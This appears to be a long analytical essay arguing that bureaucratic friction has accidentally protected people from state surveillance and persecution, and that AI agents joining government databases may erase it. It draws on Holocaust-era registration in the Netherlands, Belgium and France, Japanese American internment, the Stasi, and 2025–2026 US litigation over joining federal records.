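# Institutional friction as an accidental safeguard, and what AI agents change

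## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Institutional friction is the money, time and coordination an organization needs before it can act on information or orders. For example, government departments may keep files in formats that other departments cannot read, and a company may store billing records and complaints in separate systems. Some lawyers and technologists argue that friction, though mostly seen as waste, has also protected people, because an organization that cannot easily find someone, or cannot get its own staff to move quickly, leaves alone many people it might otherwise harm. They worry that AI agents will remove this protection before any law replaces it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as search, databases and other software.

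Suppose an aide to a state governor wants the names and home addresses of the nurses who signed a petition against the governor. The election office has the petition as scanned pages of handwritten names and towns. The nursing board can export its register as a spreadsheet sorted by license number. The motor vehicle department has the addresses, in an old database that produces text files sorted by driver number. The three sets of records share no identifier, so someone has to match people by name, and the state has eleven nurses called Maria Garcia. Each office takes weeks to answer and has a clerk or a lawyer who may ask what the list is for. By the end a dozen people know about the request, and the aide may well give up.

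If the aide has an AI agent with a login to all three systems, a one-sentence request is enough. The agent reads the handwriting, writes a short program to match the names, uses the towns to settle doubtful matches, and returns a list the same afternoon. No clerk has asked why the aide wants the list, the law has not changed, and nobody has voted to give the aide any new power.

The agent has achieved integration, which means making separate systems usable together. An organization can integrate its records by merging them into one database, or by leaving them in place and letting one agent query them all. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, sketches the querying approach for a US president, with one central interface and separate agents for State, Defense, Treasury and so on, each holding its own data. Querying creates no big new database for anyone to notice, budget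 for or forbid. It also takes fewer people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as pursuing goals that users often state in ordinary language, with far less human help or supervision than before. In the aide's case, the people who helped were the ones who asked awkward questions.

Something close to the slow version happened in Texas. The Texas Tribune, citing emails obtained by The Washington Post, reported that in June 2022 the state attorney general's office asked the Department of Public Safety for a list of people who had changed the gender on their driver's licenses. Staff found 16,466 changes over about two years, but they could not tell legal changes of sex from corrected typing errors without reading the supporting documents by hand. At ten minutes a file, that would have taken one employee more than a year. In August, the head of the license division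 told staff to wrap up the work. The department says it handed over nothing, although according to an August 18 email, a data engineer had provided the data. An AI agent that can read court orders would have removed most of the labor.

Texas later built a list with only an emailed instruction and a mailbox, which is a reason not to credit AI with too much. The Texas Tribune's *Transgender Texans blocked from changing their sex on their driver's license* (2024) described an internal email that told license staff to send the name and ID number of anyone seeking to change the sex on their license to a single address. A year later the list held 110 people, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas is making a list of transgender Texans* (2025). But this method recorded only people who came to the counter after the order went out, and it didn't help sort the 16,466 older records.

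### Constraints that nobody designed

The legal theory behind the argument comes from Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). Surden builds on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world regulate behavior as law does, by making some conduct harder or less attractive. Surden calls the physical and technical constraints "structural". An explicit structural constraint is one that somebody built for the purpose, such as a fence around a field or the encryption on a file. A latent structural constraint is a by-product of the state of technology that makes some conduct too difficult or expensive to be common.

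Surden's main example of a latent constraint is the paper court record. Court files have long contained Social Security numbers and financial details, and anyone could ask to see them, but this required a trip to the records office, repeated requests to a clerk, and a search through thousands of pages. That was too much work for anyone to do routinely for a whole city, though a determined person could manage it once. Courts unintentionally protected privacy by keeping records on paper, until the files went online in searchable form.

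Such a protection can vanish suddenly because of how it differs from a law. A law discourages conduct by degrees, since anyone willing to risk the penalty can break it. A structural barrier stops almost everyone while it is high, but once a technology removes it, there may be nothing else in the way. Lawmakers never banned the conduct because it was not happening, so there is no statute to repeal and no occasion for a debate. Surden compares the outcome to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no one decided on it. The essay is less clear about pace, since it also describes slow erosion as a technology spreads.

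A fence is built to keep people out, while a paper archive can keep out the same people by accident, and government has both kinds of barrier. The separation of powers is a deliberate one. In a 1926 dissent reprinted in The Nation's *A Pillar of American Justice*, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that its purpose was to use the inevitable friction between three departments "to save the people from autocracy." A warrant, which makes the police persuade a judge before they search, is another designed check. Both have a basis in written law, and courts can enforce them. Accidental safeguards lack these protections, and the people who would defend them often learn that they existed only after they are gone.

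In practice, designed checks rely on accidental ones. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, suggest that American checks and balances may rest on technological assumptions that AI will displace. The warrant requirement is an example. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The labor of piecing together millions of dull fragments gave the people in those records some protection, and Amodei worries that powerful AI can now do that work automatically.

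Political scientists used the term "institutional friction" earlier and more broadly. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) attributes friction to the effort of reaching agreement, carrying it out, finding relevant information, and noticing that there is something to decide. The paper compares 15 data sets on budgets, hearings, statutes, elections and stock prices. Long periods of little change alternated with large jumps, and the pattern was stronger where deciding was harder. For example, Congress made only two very minor adjustments to Social Security between 1939 and 1950, then passed a reform after which real spending rose 25% in one year and 37% in the next. The study measures policy, not the treatment of individuals, so it applies to abuse only by analogy. Still, it suggests that friction delays change more than it prevents it, and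 that it holds back good ideas along with bad ones.

### A model of cheap action

A little arithmetic shows how much work friction might be doing. Surden cites the economist Gary Becker's rule that people break a law when the benefit exceeds the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty. Add the cost of the act itself, and an organization will act against a person when

v > c + p·s

where v is what the organization gains by acting, c is the cost of acting, p is the chance that someone holds it to account, and s is the sanction if that happens.

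In an invented example, 1,000 possible targets have values to the organization spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and p·s is $100.

| Cost of acting (c) | Expected sanction (p·s) | Value needed to justify action | Targets worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850 | $100 | $950 | about 50 |
| $3 | $100 | $103 | about 897 |
| $3 | $50 | $53 | about 947 |
| $3 | $947 | $950 | about 50 |

When the cost falls from $850 to $3, the organization goes from about 50 targets to about 897, even though its motives and the law haven't changed. To get back to 50, the expected sanction has to rise from $100 to $947. If the $100 came from a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 penalty, overseers would have to catch about 95% of cases, or lawmakers would have to raise the penalty to $9,470. If the penalty were capped at $500, even certain punishment would leave about 497 people worth pursuing.

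Agents might also lower p, as in the third row, because fewer employees would know about each act and be able to report it. Agents could instead raise p if they kept complete logs and an outside inspector read them.

How abrupt the change is depends on how the values are spread. With an even spread, each dollar cut from the cost adds about one target, so the change is gradual. If all 1,000 people were worth between $400 and $500, the organization would pursue nobody at a cost of $400 and nearly everybody at $300, which is Surden's switch. In the model, friction never protected the few targets worth more than $950, such as a leading dissident on whom a government will spend whatever it takes. Because v measures value to the organization, whatever its purpose, some of the 847 new targets might be tax cheats.

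### The four premises and what would refute them

The argument begins with the claim that friction limited abuse in the past. It would fail if governments with poor records and slow offices had persecuted and spied as widely as better organized governments with the same aims, or if friction had mostly stopped harmless work. Texas provides some evidence for each side. The manual search stalled a list in 2022, but a simple order produced a smaller one two years later.

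The next premise is that capable agents remove much of this friction. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the US Justice Department, makes this claim in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). Drawing on that experience, Rozenshtein describes a bureaucracy with scattered decisions, walled-off information and staff whom no president could supervise. Rozenshtein expects AI to end that, and cites Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis program in which 20 people with AI do what once took 2,000. The premise would be wrong if agents matched records too badly for anyone to act on the results, or if the main obstacle were getting permission to see the files rather than searching them. It also depends on adoption, and O'Keefe and colleagues, including Rozenshtein, conceded in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform the executive branch. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised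 to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that a federal inventory from April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot. These counts give little indication of how many uses reach across separate systems.

Making action easier would matter less if law and oversight supplied the missing restraint, so the argument also needs the premise that they do not do so by default. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) found few laws that limit what the US government can do with AI. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in a brief to a federal appeals court that existing law is inadequate for AI tools applied to the government's huge stores of personal data. Both are advocacy groups, and they filed in support of Anthropic, which had a dispute with the Pentagon over such uses. Existing law does set some limits. DiNapoli notes that the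 Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would bind even a president's own AI model.

This premise would be wrong if lawmakers quickly passed legislation aimed at the conduct AI has made easier. Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a federal spying power, expired on June 12, 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). The expiry is weak evidence that lawmakers respond to AI, because Democrats were withholding their votes over a presidential appointment.

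The last premise is that an organization can keep the protective part of friction without unacceptable drawbacks. Surden points out that latent constraints are crude and block good conduct along with bad, so a narrower replacement could in principle do better. But Surden also points out that people can break a legal replacement. The premise is false if every limit strict enough to stop misuse also blocks most useful work, or if the officials a limit is meant to restrain can switch it off.

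### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Besides Rozenshtein, the argument's clearest advocate is the law professor Michael Livermore. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he argues that liberal democracy depends on officials who can resist orders, though he accepts that automation may be defensible for public purchasing in a country with a corruption problem, such as Albania. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument from officials to citizens. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given people leverage that AI could weaken.

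Other writers defend only some friction. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, Gao calls friction a pillar of democracy but welcomes machine translation, because language barriers shut citizens out of public services. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats friction as bad by default, except where it is "load bearing," meaning that some system works only because an action is a nuisance. For example, courts can cope with lawsuits partly because suing is expensive and annoying, and cheap AI filings could swamp them.

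Opponents see the state's slowness itself as the abuse. The Washington Examiner piece endorses the complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that scarcity caused by regulation helps only those who profit from it, and points to writers on the left and politicians on the right who now agree on cutting red tape. Much of this criticism concerns a different kind of delay. A builder waiting for a permit wants something from the state, while the nurses on the aide's list want the state to leave them alone. A government could speed up the permit without making the list any easier to compile. The main disagreement is over officials who stall an elected president's lawful program. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people differ on how far that kind of friction is a proper check, and they see significant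 benefits in a president being able to carry out a policy agenda.

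## Whether gaps in official records limited past persecution and surveillance

People who think that poor records can save lives often point to the German occupation of western Europe. The Netherlands had better population records than Belgium or France, and a far larger share of its Jews died. If the records explain that difference, poorer records saved tens of thousands of people in Belgium and France.

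| Country | Jewish population | Deaths | Share who died | Regular local police's share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% | 24% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | over 25,000 | 38% | 17% |
| France | 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% | at least 61% |

The death figures come from *The Netherlands*, by the historians Griffioen and Zeller. The police figures come from their chapter for an EHRI online course, *General Introduction Part II*. The chapter rounds the death shares to 75, 40 and 25 percent, and its French police figure includes people who died in French internment camps.

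### How the occupiers used Dutch records

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 they held a separate card for every resident. People had to report each change of address. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how the German occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews directly from these cards, without asking anyone to come forward. Lentz, the civil servant who headed the national inspectorate of the registers, told them this would not work because the cards showed only who belonged to a Jewish congregation, while the German definition of a Jew depended on grandparents. Tracing everyone's grandparents through older records would take years.

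The occupiers got around this obstacle with a decree. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to the local mayor, and Lentz drafted the instructions. As in Texas, a simple order replaced a laborious search, but this one reached nearly everybody. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered, of whom the Germans classed 140,001 as full Jews. Many complied because they assumed that officials could find the information in the registers anyway.

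The existing registers then kept the new list up to date. Clerks wrote a "J" on the cards of Jewish residents and attached a clip so that they could find the cards quickly. Lentz rented a punch-card machine to process the forms. According to a report signed by the German official Wimmer and reproduced in part by Lernen aus der Geschichte, address changes were logged quickly because of the close link with the population registers. In the summer of 1942 municipalities sent current addresses to the German office in charge of deportations. Most Jews received a summons at the listed address, or police came there to fetch them.

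Accurate counting also kept some people from being exempted from deportation. On the 1941 forms, 18,886 people classified as full Jews said they were married to non-Jews, a group the Germans later decided not to deport. Officials doubted the number and demanded new declarations, and by late November 1942 only about 9,500 people had made one. Tammes suggests that without the registration and the counts, thousands more might have qualified for the exemption.

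### Rival explanations

In Croes's summary of the debate, the historian J.C.H. Blom emphasized how thorough the Dutch bureaucracy was, especially its nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Belgium and France had worse records and a stronger tradition of evading the state.

But Belgium and France both registered their Jews during the occupation. Every Belgian municipality took part, and Antwerp temporarily hired 40 extra staff for its register. When the Germans arrived in France, nobody knew how many Jews lived there, because the last census to ask about religion dated from 1872. The provincial lists made during the occupation had typing errors and missing details. In Paris, however, a police department kept its register of Jews up to date, and in July 1942 French police used names and addresses from French files to arrest almost 13,000 people there. By the time the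 deportations started, the three countries' records differed much less than in 1940.

Griffioen and Zeller give more weight to who ran the occupation. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration full of committed Nazis, and the German police there could act almost without interference. The generals who ran Belgium and occupied France had other priorities, such as keeping order and supplying the war effort. The French government at Vichy first helped deport foreign Jews, then stopped large-scale arrests in September 1942 after church protests and American pressure. As a result, thirty trains Germany had set aside for October went unused.

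The chance to hide also came at different times in Belgium and the Netherlands. In Belgium, violent roundups in August and September 1942 frightened the remaining Jews into going underground. From October, Belgians of all kinds were hiding from forced labor in Germany, and the networks that helped them could help Jews too. Similar networks appeared in the Netherlands about eight months later, after most of the deportations. Meanwhile, the German police there had handed out temporary exemptions from deportation, 46,000 at the peak in December 1942, and then withdrew them in stages. An address list is useful to the police only while people still live at the listed addresses, and this deception tended to keep people with exemptions at theirs.

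A population register hardly mattered for some arrests, because the Germans already knew where the victims were. More than 20,000 people, about a fifth of all those deported from the Netherlands, came from Jewish labor camps, hospitals, orphanages and homes for the elderly.

Griffioen and Zeller quantify one cause, the role of the regular police. Dutch regular police arrested about 19% of all Jews in the Netherlands, while Belgian regular police helped to arrest about 7% of those in Belgium. The difference of 12 percentage points is about a third of the 35-point gap between the two countries' death rates. This calculation assumes that nobody else would have caught the people the police arrested, which is doubtful for anyone living openly at a registered address.

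### Tests across countries and towns

Tammes tested the role of registration across 21 countries and territories that the Germans occupied or that collaborated with them. If registration was essential, places without it should have had low death rates. Denmark did, but in the other three places with no general registration, between 90 and 100 percent of Jews died. Among places that registered Jews before deporting them, the death rate ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece. Each step toward less registration was associated with a death rate about 10.6 percentage points higher, the opposite of what we would expect if registration was essential, but with so few cases, chance could easily produce a difference that large (p = 0.196).

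In much of eastern Europe, the killers shot people in or near their home towns, and local police or neighbors pointed out the victims. A survivor from Kavala recalled that registration there was unnecessary, since everyone knew who was Jewish. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* describes perpetrators combining paper records with local knowledge. Killings without registration don't show that records were useless elsewhere, because registration was often missing where the killers needed it least, in places where Jews lived close together and many locals were willing to help find them.

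Comparing Dutch towns removes many of these differences. All the municipalities used the same forms, and Tammes found no sign that any of them sabotaged the registration. Yet in Croes and Tammes's data, 52% of the Jews registered in Enschede survived, against 12% in Winschoten. Officials in the province of Zeeland began listing Jews in June 1940, before any decree. Zeeland still had the highest survival rate in the country, although few Jews lived there. *Surviving the Holocaust* finds that the chance of survival differed between social groups even within Amsterdam's registration list of about 77,000 names.

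Croes found that fewer Jews survived in towns with a larger share of pro-German policemen, and more survived where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity. The hunt for people in hiding also mattered. Croes estimates that the Germans and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of about 28,000 Jews who hid in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 of roughly 25,000 in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch share was closer to a third. In the southern province of Limburg, the share caught was about 10%, roughly a third of Amsterdam's rate, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). People in hiding had left their registered addresses, so hunters relied more on informers, searches and bounties.

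Comparing Dutch towns can show that registration alone didn't determine who survived, but it cannot measure an effect that all the towns shared. If worse records had saved an extra 10% of the Jews in every town, the national death rate would have been 10 points lower, but the differences between towns would have been the same. Croes therefore goes too far in concluding that nearly complete registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate, on the grounds that it was the same everywhere while survival varied.

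A newer study of Germany comes closer to testing the friction argument because it compares local governments of different quality under the same regime. *The Cost of State-Building* (Heldring 2025) examines towns within 50 kilometers of the old borders of Prussia, which had built unusually effective local administration before it unified Germany in 1871. For a given Jewish population in 1939, formerly Prussian towns deported 36% more Jews than towns outside the old borders. Local officials tracked where Jews lived, drew up deportation lists and organized transport to the station. Deportation was also more effective at stops on the Prussian side than at other stops on the same train's route.

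Greater hatred of Jews does not seem to explain why Prussian towns deported more of them. Heldring found no difference between Prussian and other towns in 744 incidents of antisemitic harassment and violence from before 1933, when local government was not involved in persecution. The Prussian towns were also better at collecting taxes and trash. This is good evidence that weak administration reduced the number of people a regime could deport, although it reflects many administrative abilities, of which record-keeping is only one. Administrative capacity did the most harm where the Nazi vote had been higher and district administrators were more zealous.

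None of these studies measures how much records contributed to the Dutch death rate. If the police account for 12 of the 35 percentage points between the Dutch and Belgian death rates, the other 23 reflect the combined effect of the occupation regime, the deception, the late hiding networks and the records. But 23 points is not a firm upper limit for the effect of records, because the police worked from address lists and records may therefore have contributed to their 12 points too. The best reading is that good records made deportation faster and more complete, but that the power of the German police and the late start of organized hiding probably mattered more.

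### Attempts to sabotage the records

Some people tried to create friction on purpose. René Carmille, who headed the national statistics service of Vichy France, was a punch-card enthusiast. He proposed a national census that would, among other things, identify Jews by a hole in a card, according to the statistics magazine Significance. But according to a sympathetic portrait in La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), he also stalled the processing of about 110,000 forms that the Vichy agency for Jewish affairs had collected, giving the orders to delay by word of mouth. After three years the work had produced only anonymous totals, which were still unfinished when he was arrested in February 1944.

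The delay probably contributed little to France's lower death rate, because one official could slow down only one set of records and the state had others. The forms were split between offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges, while the Paris police had their own register and used French files for the largest roundup.

Dutch saboteurs faced the same problem of duplicates. In 1943 a resistance group that forged identity cards attacked the Amsterdam population register, because officials could expose a forgery by checking it against the files. Anne Frank House's *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* reports that only 15% of the data was completely lost, but the archive was unusable for a long time, and civil servants in touch with the resistance used the confusion to insert false entries. The Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers.

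In April 1944, British aircraft destroyed the building in The Hague that held most of the original registration forms. According to Anne Frank House, the raid killed 59 employees, some of whom had been secretly sabotaging identity checks, and made it much easier to hide people and forge cards. But the last big roundups in Amsterdam had taken place seven months earlier, and the deportation office already had its own copy of the personal details. Typists from the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had imposed on the Jewish population, had been made to retype the forms in 1941. The attack therefore helped people with false papers more than people still at their registered addresses.

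### Census tables and Japanese Americans

During the Second World War, the United States government did not need a complete list of names to force Japanese Americans from their homes on the West Coast into internment camps. The Census Bureau had promised to keep answers confidential, and for decades it denied having given out information about individuals. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson searched the archives to find out what the bureau had handed over.

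In 2000, researchers found that Census Bureau officials had supplied counts of people of Japanese ancestry by city block. A news article quoted by the blog Super Punch (2019) lists seven states where this happened: California, Arizona, Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Idaho and Arkansas. Kenneth Prewitt, then the bureau's director, apologized publicly. In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, Prewitt explains that the tables identified no individual but told the authorities which blocks to go to. Once the government had decided to remove the whole group, knowing the blocks was enough to speed up the removal.

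Seltzer and Anderson found the individual records in 2007. In August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau Jr. had asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., because the Secret Service was investigating reported threats against President Roosevelt. The Census Bureau supplied each person's name, address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. The list covered only the Washington area and came after the removals on the West Coast, so it cannot explain them.

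Both transfers appear to have been legal. In March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the bureau share census data with other agencies for use in the war. That provision lasted until 1947. Seltzer and Anderson say the bureau itself helped lobby for it. The bureau's previous director had been forced to retire after the 1940 election, and his successor, J.C. Capt, supported removing the confidentiality rules.

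This case therefore illustrates the weakness of written law as much as the role of friction. Congress suspended a deliberate legal protection with a single act, three decades before the Privacy Act of 1974 set general rules for federal records. Finding people was still difficult after that, but the block tables made it easier. The same method remains available. According to Fordham University, the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security data from the 2000 census on people of Arab ancestry, broken down by zip code.

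### What the Stasi paid for paper

East Germany is the hardest case for the view that friction prevents abuse. Its secret police, the Stasi, watched the population using paper files and human informers. According to the Stasi Records Archive (BStU), the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators in the late 1980s. In a country of 16 million, that is one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one for every 57 if informers are included. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), reporting research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, says that about 620,000 people informed for the Stasi over the life of the state.

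In the model from the previous section, the cost of each act of surveillance was high, but the government valued surveillance even more and had little reason to fear a penalty. Friction therefore made surveillance expensive but did not prevent it. At the same ratios, a country of 340 million people would need about 1.9 million full-time officers and 4 million informers. A government with the same aims but less money, or fewer citizens willing to inform, would have had to watch fewer people.

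It is harder to say whether the cost of surveillance also protected anyone in East Germany. The Stasi grew every year, which suggests that its leaders wanted more surveillance than they could afford. But a bureaucracy can also grow for internal reasons. The argument depends on how many people escaped attention because no officer had time to read their files, and the staff figures do not show this.

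### Why these cases are hard to read

The three western European countries differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. Griffioen and Zeller's framework lists 35 characteristics that might explain the death rates, and with only three countries, many combinations of them fit the rates equally well. Heldring's comparison is more convincing because the towns were close together and under the same government, but few episodes of persecution allow such a close comparison.

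Persecutors also adapt when records are missing. In Athens and the formerly Italian zone of France, missing lists of Jews made German persecution slower and cruder but did not stop it. The Italians destroyed their lists when they withdrew from Athens after their surrender in 1943. The Germans demanded a new list from the Jewish community, and when Rabbi Elia Barzilai and other leaders refused, the Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue. In March 1944 they began deporting people from the city. In the formerly Italian zone of France, SS men without lists seized men on the street and deported those who were circumcised.

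A delay can save lives if the persecutor runs out of time. In Belgium, about 500 Jews whom the Germans had caught in hiding escaped deportation in the confusion of the occupation's last days. The same delay would help much less against a government that stays in power, as East Germany's did for four decades.

The cases where friction worked best may be missing from the historical record. An official who gives up on a list because it would take too long to compile creates no victims and may leave no file. Even disclosures that did happen can be hard to trace. HeraldNet reported that the Census Bureau had no record of the 1943 Washington list, and that Seltzer and Anderson found the evidence in the papers of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. Studying only known persecutions therefore makes friction look weaker than it was. But the missing cases can't count as evidence that friction worked,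 since an official may have dropped a plan for some other reason.

Denmark is a rare case in which there is evidence that the occupiers lacked a list of Jews, because they tried to steal one. In August 1943 three men took papers from the law office of the Jewish community's chairman, and in September German soldiers raided the community's offices. They found little, because the community's leaders had moved their files to public archives nine days before the raid. Tammes partly credits the lack of a register for the survival of more than 90% of Danish Jews. But the German plan to round them up also leaked, a rabbi warned the congregation, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people by boat to neutral Sweden. Even with a full list of addresses, the Germans might have found most of the homes empty.

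## Legal limits on joining government databases

The United States never had a national population register like the Dutch one. For most of the twentieth century, federal agencies kept their own files on paper, and an official who wanted all the records on one person had to ask each agency in turn. Nobody designed this arrangement to protect privacy. When computers made it easier to combine the files, Congress began to require some of this separation by law.

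Congress first limited the joining of government databases by declining to fund the National Data Center. A committee of social scientists had proposed the center in 1965 to hold statistical records from many agencies on tape so that researchers could use them together. At House hearings in 1966, critics warned that it would end up with a file on every citizen. Congress passed no rule against joining records, however, so agencies' files stayed apart mainly because combining them was expensive.

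*Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a report by the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, traces the political support for the Privacy Act of 1974 to the spread of mainframe computers, Watergate, and COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against political groups. President Ford signed the act on December 31, 1974. The original bill would have covered private data banks too, but the final law applies only to federal agencies.

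The act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, regulates each "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier, such as a number or a fingerprint. An agency may not disclose a record from such a system to anyone, including another agency, without the person's written consent, unless one of 13 exceptions applies. One of the broadest allows disclosure for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish each new routine use at least 30 days in advance and invite comments. These restrictions are a form of purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another.

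Agencies soon used the exceptions to compare their records. In 1977 the federal welfare department began comparing welfare rolls with the government payroll to catch employees drawing benefits they were not entitled to, and other agencies adopted the method. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 allows such comparisons but slows them by requiring a written agreement between the agencies and approval by an internal board. Before cutting off someone's benefits, an agency must normally verify the match and give the person a chance to contest it. These requirements are deliberate friction, meaning delays or approval steps that lawmakers add to prevent misuse.

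After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Pentagon research agency started Total Information Awareness, a project to search travel, financial, medical and other records for signs of terrorist planning. Congress again withheld money, ending the project's funding in September 2003, but it did not ban this kind of search. It let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later traced parts of the project to the National Security Agency.

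### The push to join records since 2025

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which describes barriers between agencies' data as causing duplication and making fraud harder to detect. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), agency heads must give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records so they can find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads must also secure "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, including data held by private companies.

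Officials have since drawn on a wide range of records. Trahan's office says immigration authorities merged their own data with information from the tax agency (IRS), the Social Security Administration, and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The Department of Agriculture set out to consolidate data on people who apply for food aid. Whistleblowers reported that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Trump created, had copied personal data out of government systems. An order on elections that March, separate from the one on silos, opened Social Security records for checks on voters.

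The government's case for matching databases involves large sums. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Agencies reported about $162 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2024, though this includes payments that may have been correct but lacked paperwork. Matching can recover some of this money. Congress gave the Treasury three years of access to Social Security's full list of deaths, and the Treasury reported in January 2025 that it had prevented or recovered $31 million in payments in the first five months.

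Sharing can also spare people from proving the same facts to several offices. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) criticizes the current campaign but accepts in its July 2026 report *What Is a Database?* that limited exchanges reduce paperwork and help prevent fraud, according to MeriTalk. Trahan's office adds that the Privacy Act applies much the same rules to a staff directory and an investigative database. As a result, it says, harmless sharing is needlessly hard and dangerous uses get too little scrutiny.

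But the death list is a poor argument for such a broad order. The list is used only to check whether a payee is still alive, a purpose that Congress approved. The order covers nearly every unclassified record, and ACLU (2025) warned that officials would be able to look up hundreds of data points about almost anyone in the country. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order sacrifices privacy to serve deportation goals. The official fraud figures cannot settle this disagreement because they measure how much money the government loses and provide little evidence of how much wider access would recover.

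### What the courts have decided

CDT counted more than 20 lawsuits by July 2026 alleging that agencies had broken privacy laws. The rulings are mixed, and many are provisional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a challenge continued. That November a federal judge in Washington halted an IRS arrangement that had already given immigration officers the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, because tax law sets its own strict conditions for disclosure. In December a judge in California let immigration officers use basic details from Medicaid, such as addresses and citizenship, but not medical records.

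The most important case concerns SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system that agencies used for decades to check one by one whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 DHS linked it to Social Security records and let states check voters in bulk. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes the process, a state uploads a name with a date of birth or Social Security number. DHS passes the details to Social Security, which searches its files and returns the person's full name, Social Security number, birth date and citizenship status. DHS then tells the state either that the person is a citizen or that it needs more information. If SAVE can't confirm citizenship, the state must ask the person for proof.

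By April 2026, officials had checked more than 60 million voters this way and flagged 21,000, or about one in 2,900, as possible noncitizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*). Some of those flagged were citizens. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager, lost his Texas registration because he did not answer a letter in time. He got it back after he renewed his passport and showed it to county officials. The new system made checking easier for the state, but some citizens had to correct its mistakes themselves.

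In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the overhaul violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. DHS and the Social Security Administration had published the required notices only after the plaintiffs sued, and had changed nothing in response to tens of thousands of negative comments. In September, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

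The Supreme Court suspended it three weeks later. The majority thought that the plaintiffs probably had a right to sue but would probably lose, because a 1996 immigration law bars anyone from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the 1996 law stops officials from blocking such exchanges but does not cancel limits that Congress wrote into other statutes. The majority replied that an official who invokes one of those limits is blocking the exchange. SAVE can therefore keep running during the appeal.

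The government has had less success in collecting voter lists for itself. The Justice Department demanded complete, unredacted lists from every state and sued each state that refused. On October 9, 2026, Sooknanan struck down this policy too. The judge declined to suspend that decision during the government's appeal in a November 2 opinion, *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Part of the dispute concerns a 1960 civil rights law that lets the department demand election records only if it gives its legal basis and purpose. The government has since described its letters as polite requests, but Sooknanan pointed out that it had written in them that the attorney general was "demanding" the lists.

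Many of these outcomes depend on a statute that covers one kind of data. Tax law protected addresses at the IRS, election law protected voter lists, and an immigration law probably removes protection from citizenship records. None of the rulings established a general rule against joining records.

Congress could limit the joining of government databases, or it could make the administration's approach permanent. A House bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the executive order on information silos into law. EPIC, a privacy group and a plaintiff in the SAVE case, says that three fraud-prevention bills up for a House vote in June 2026 would entrench DOGE's methods. Trahan's office wants Congress to abolish the routine-use exception instead.

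### One question to three agencies

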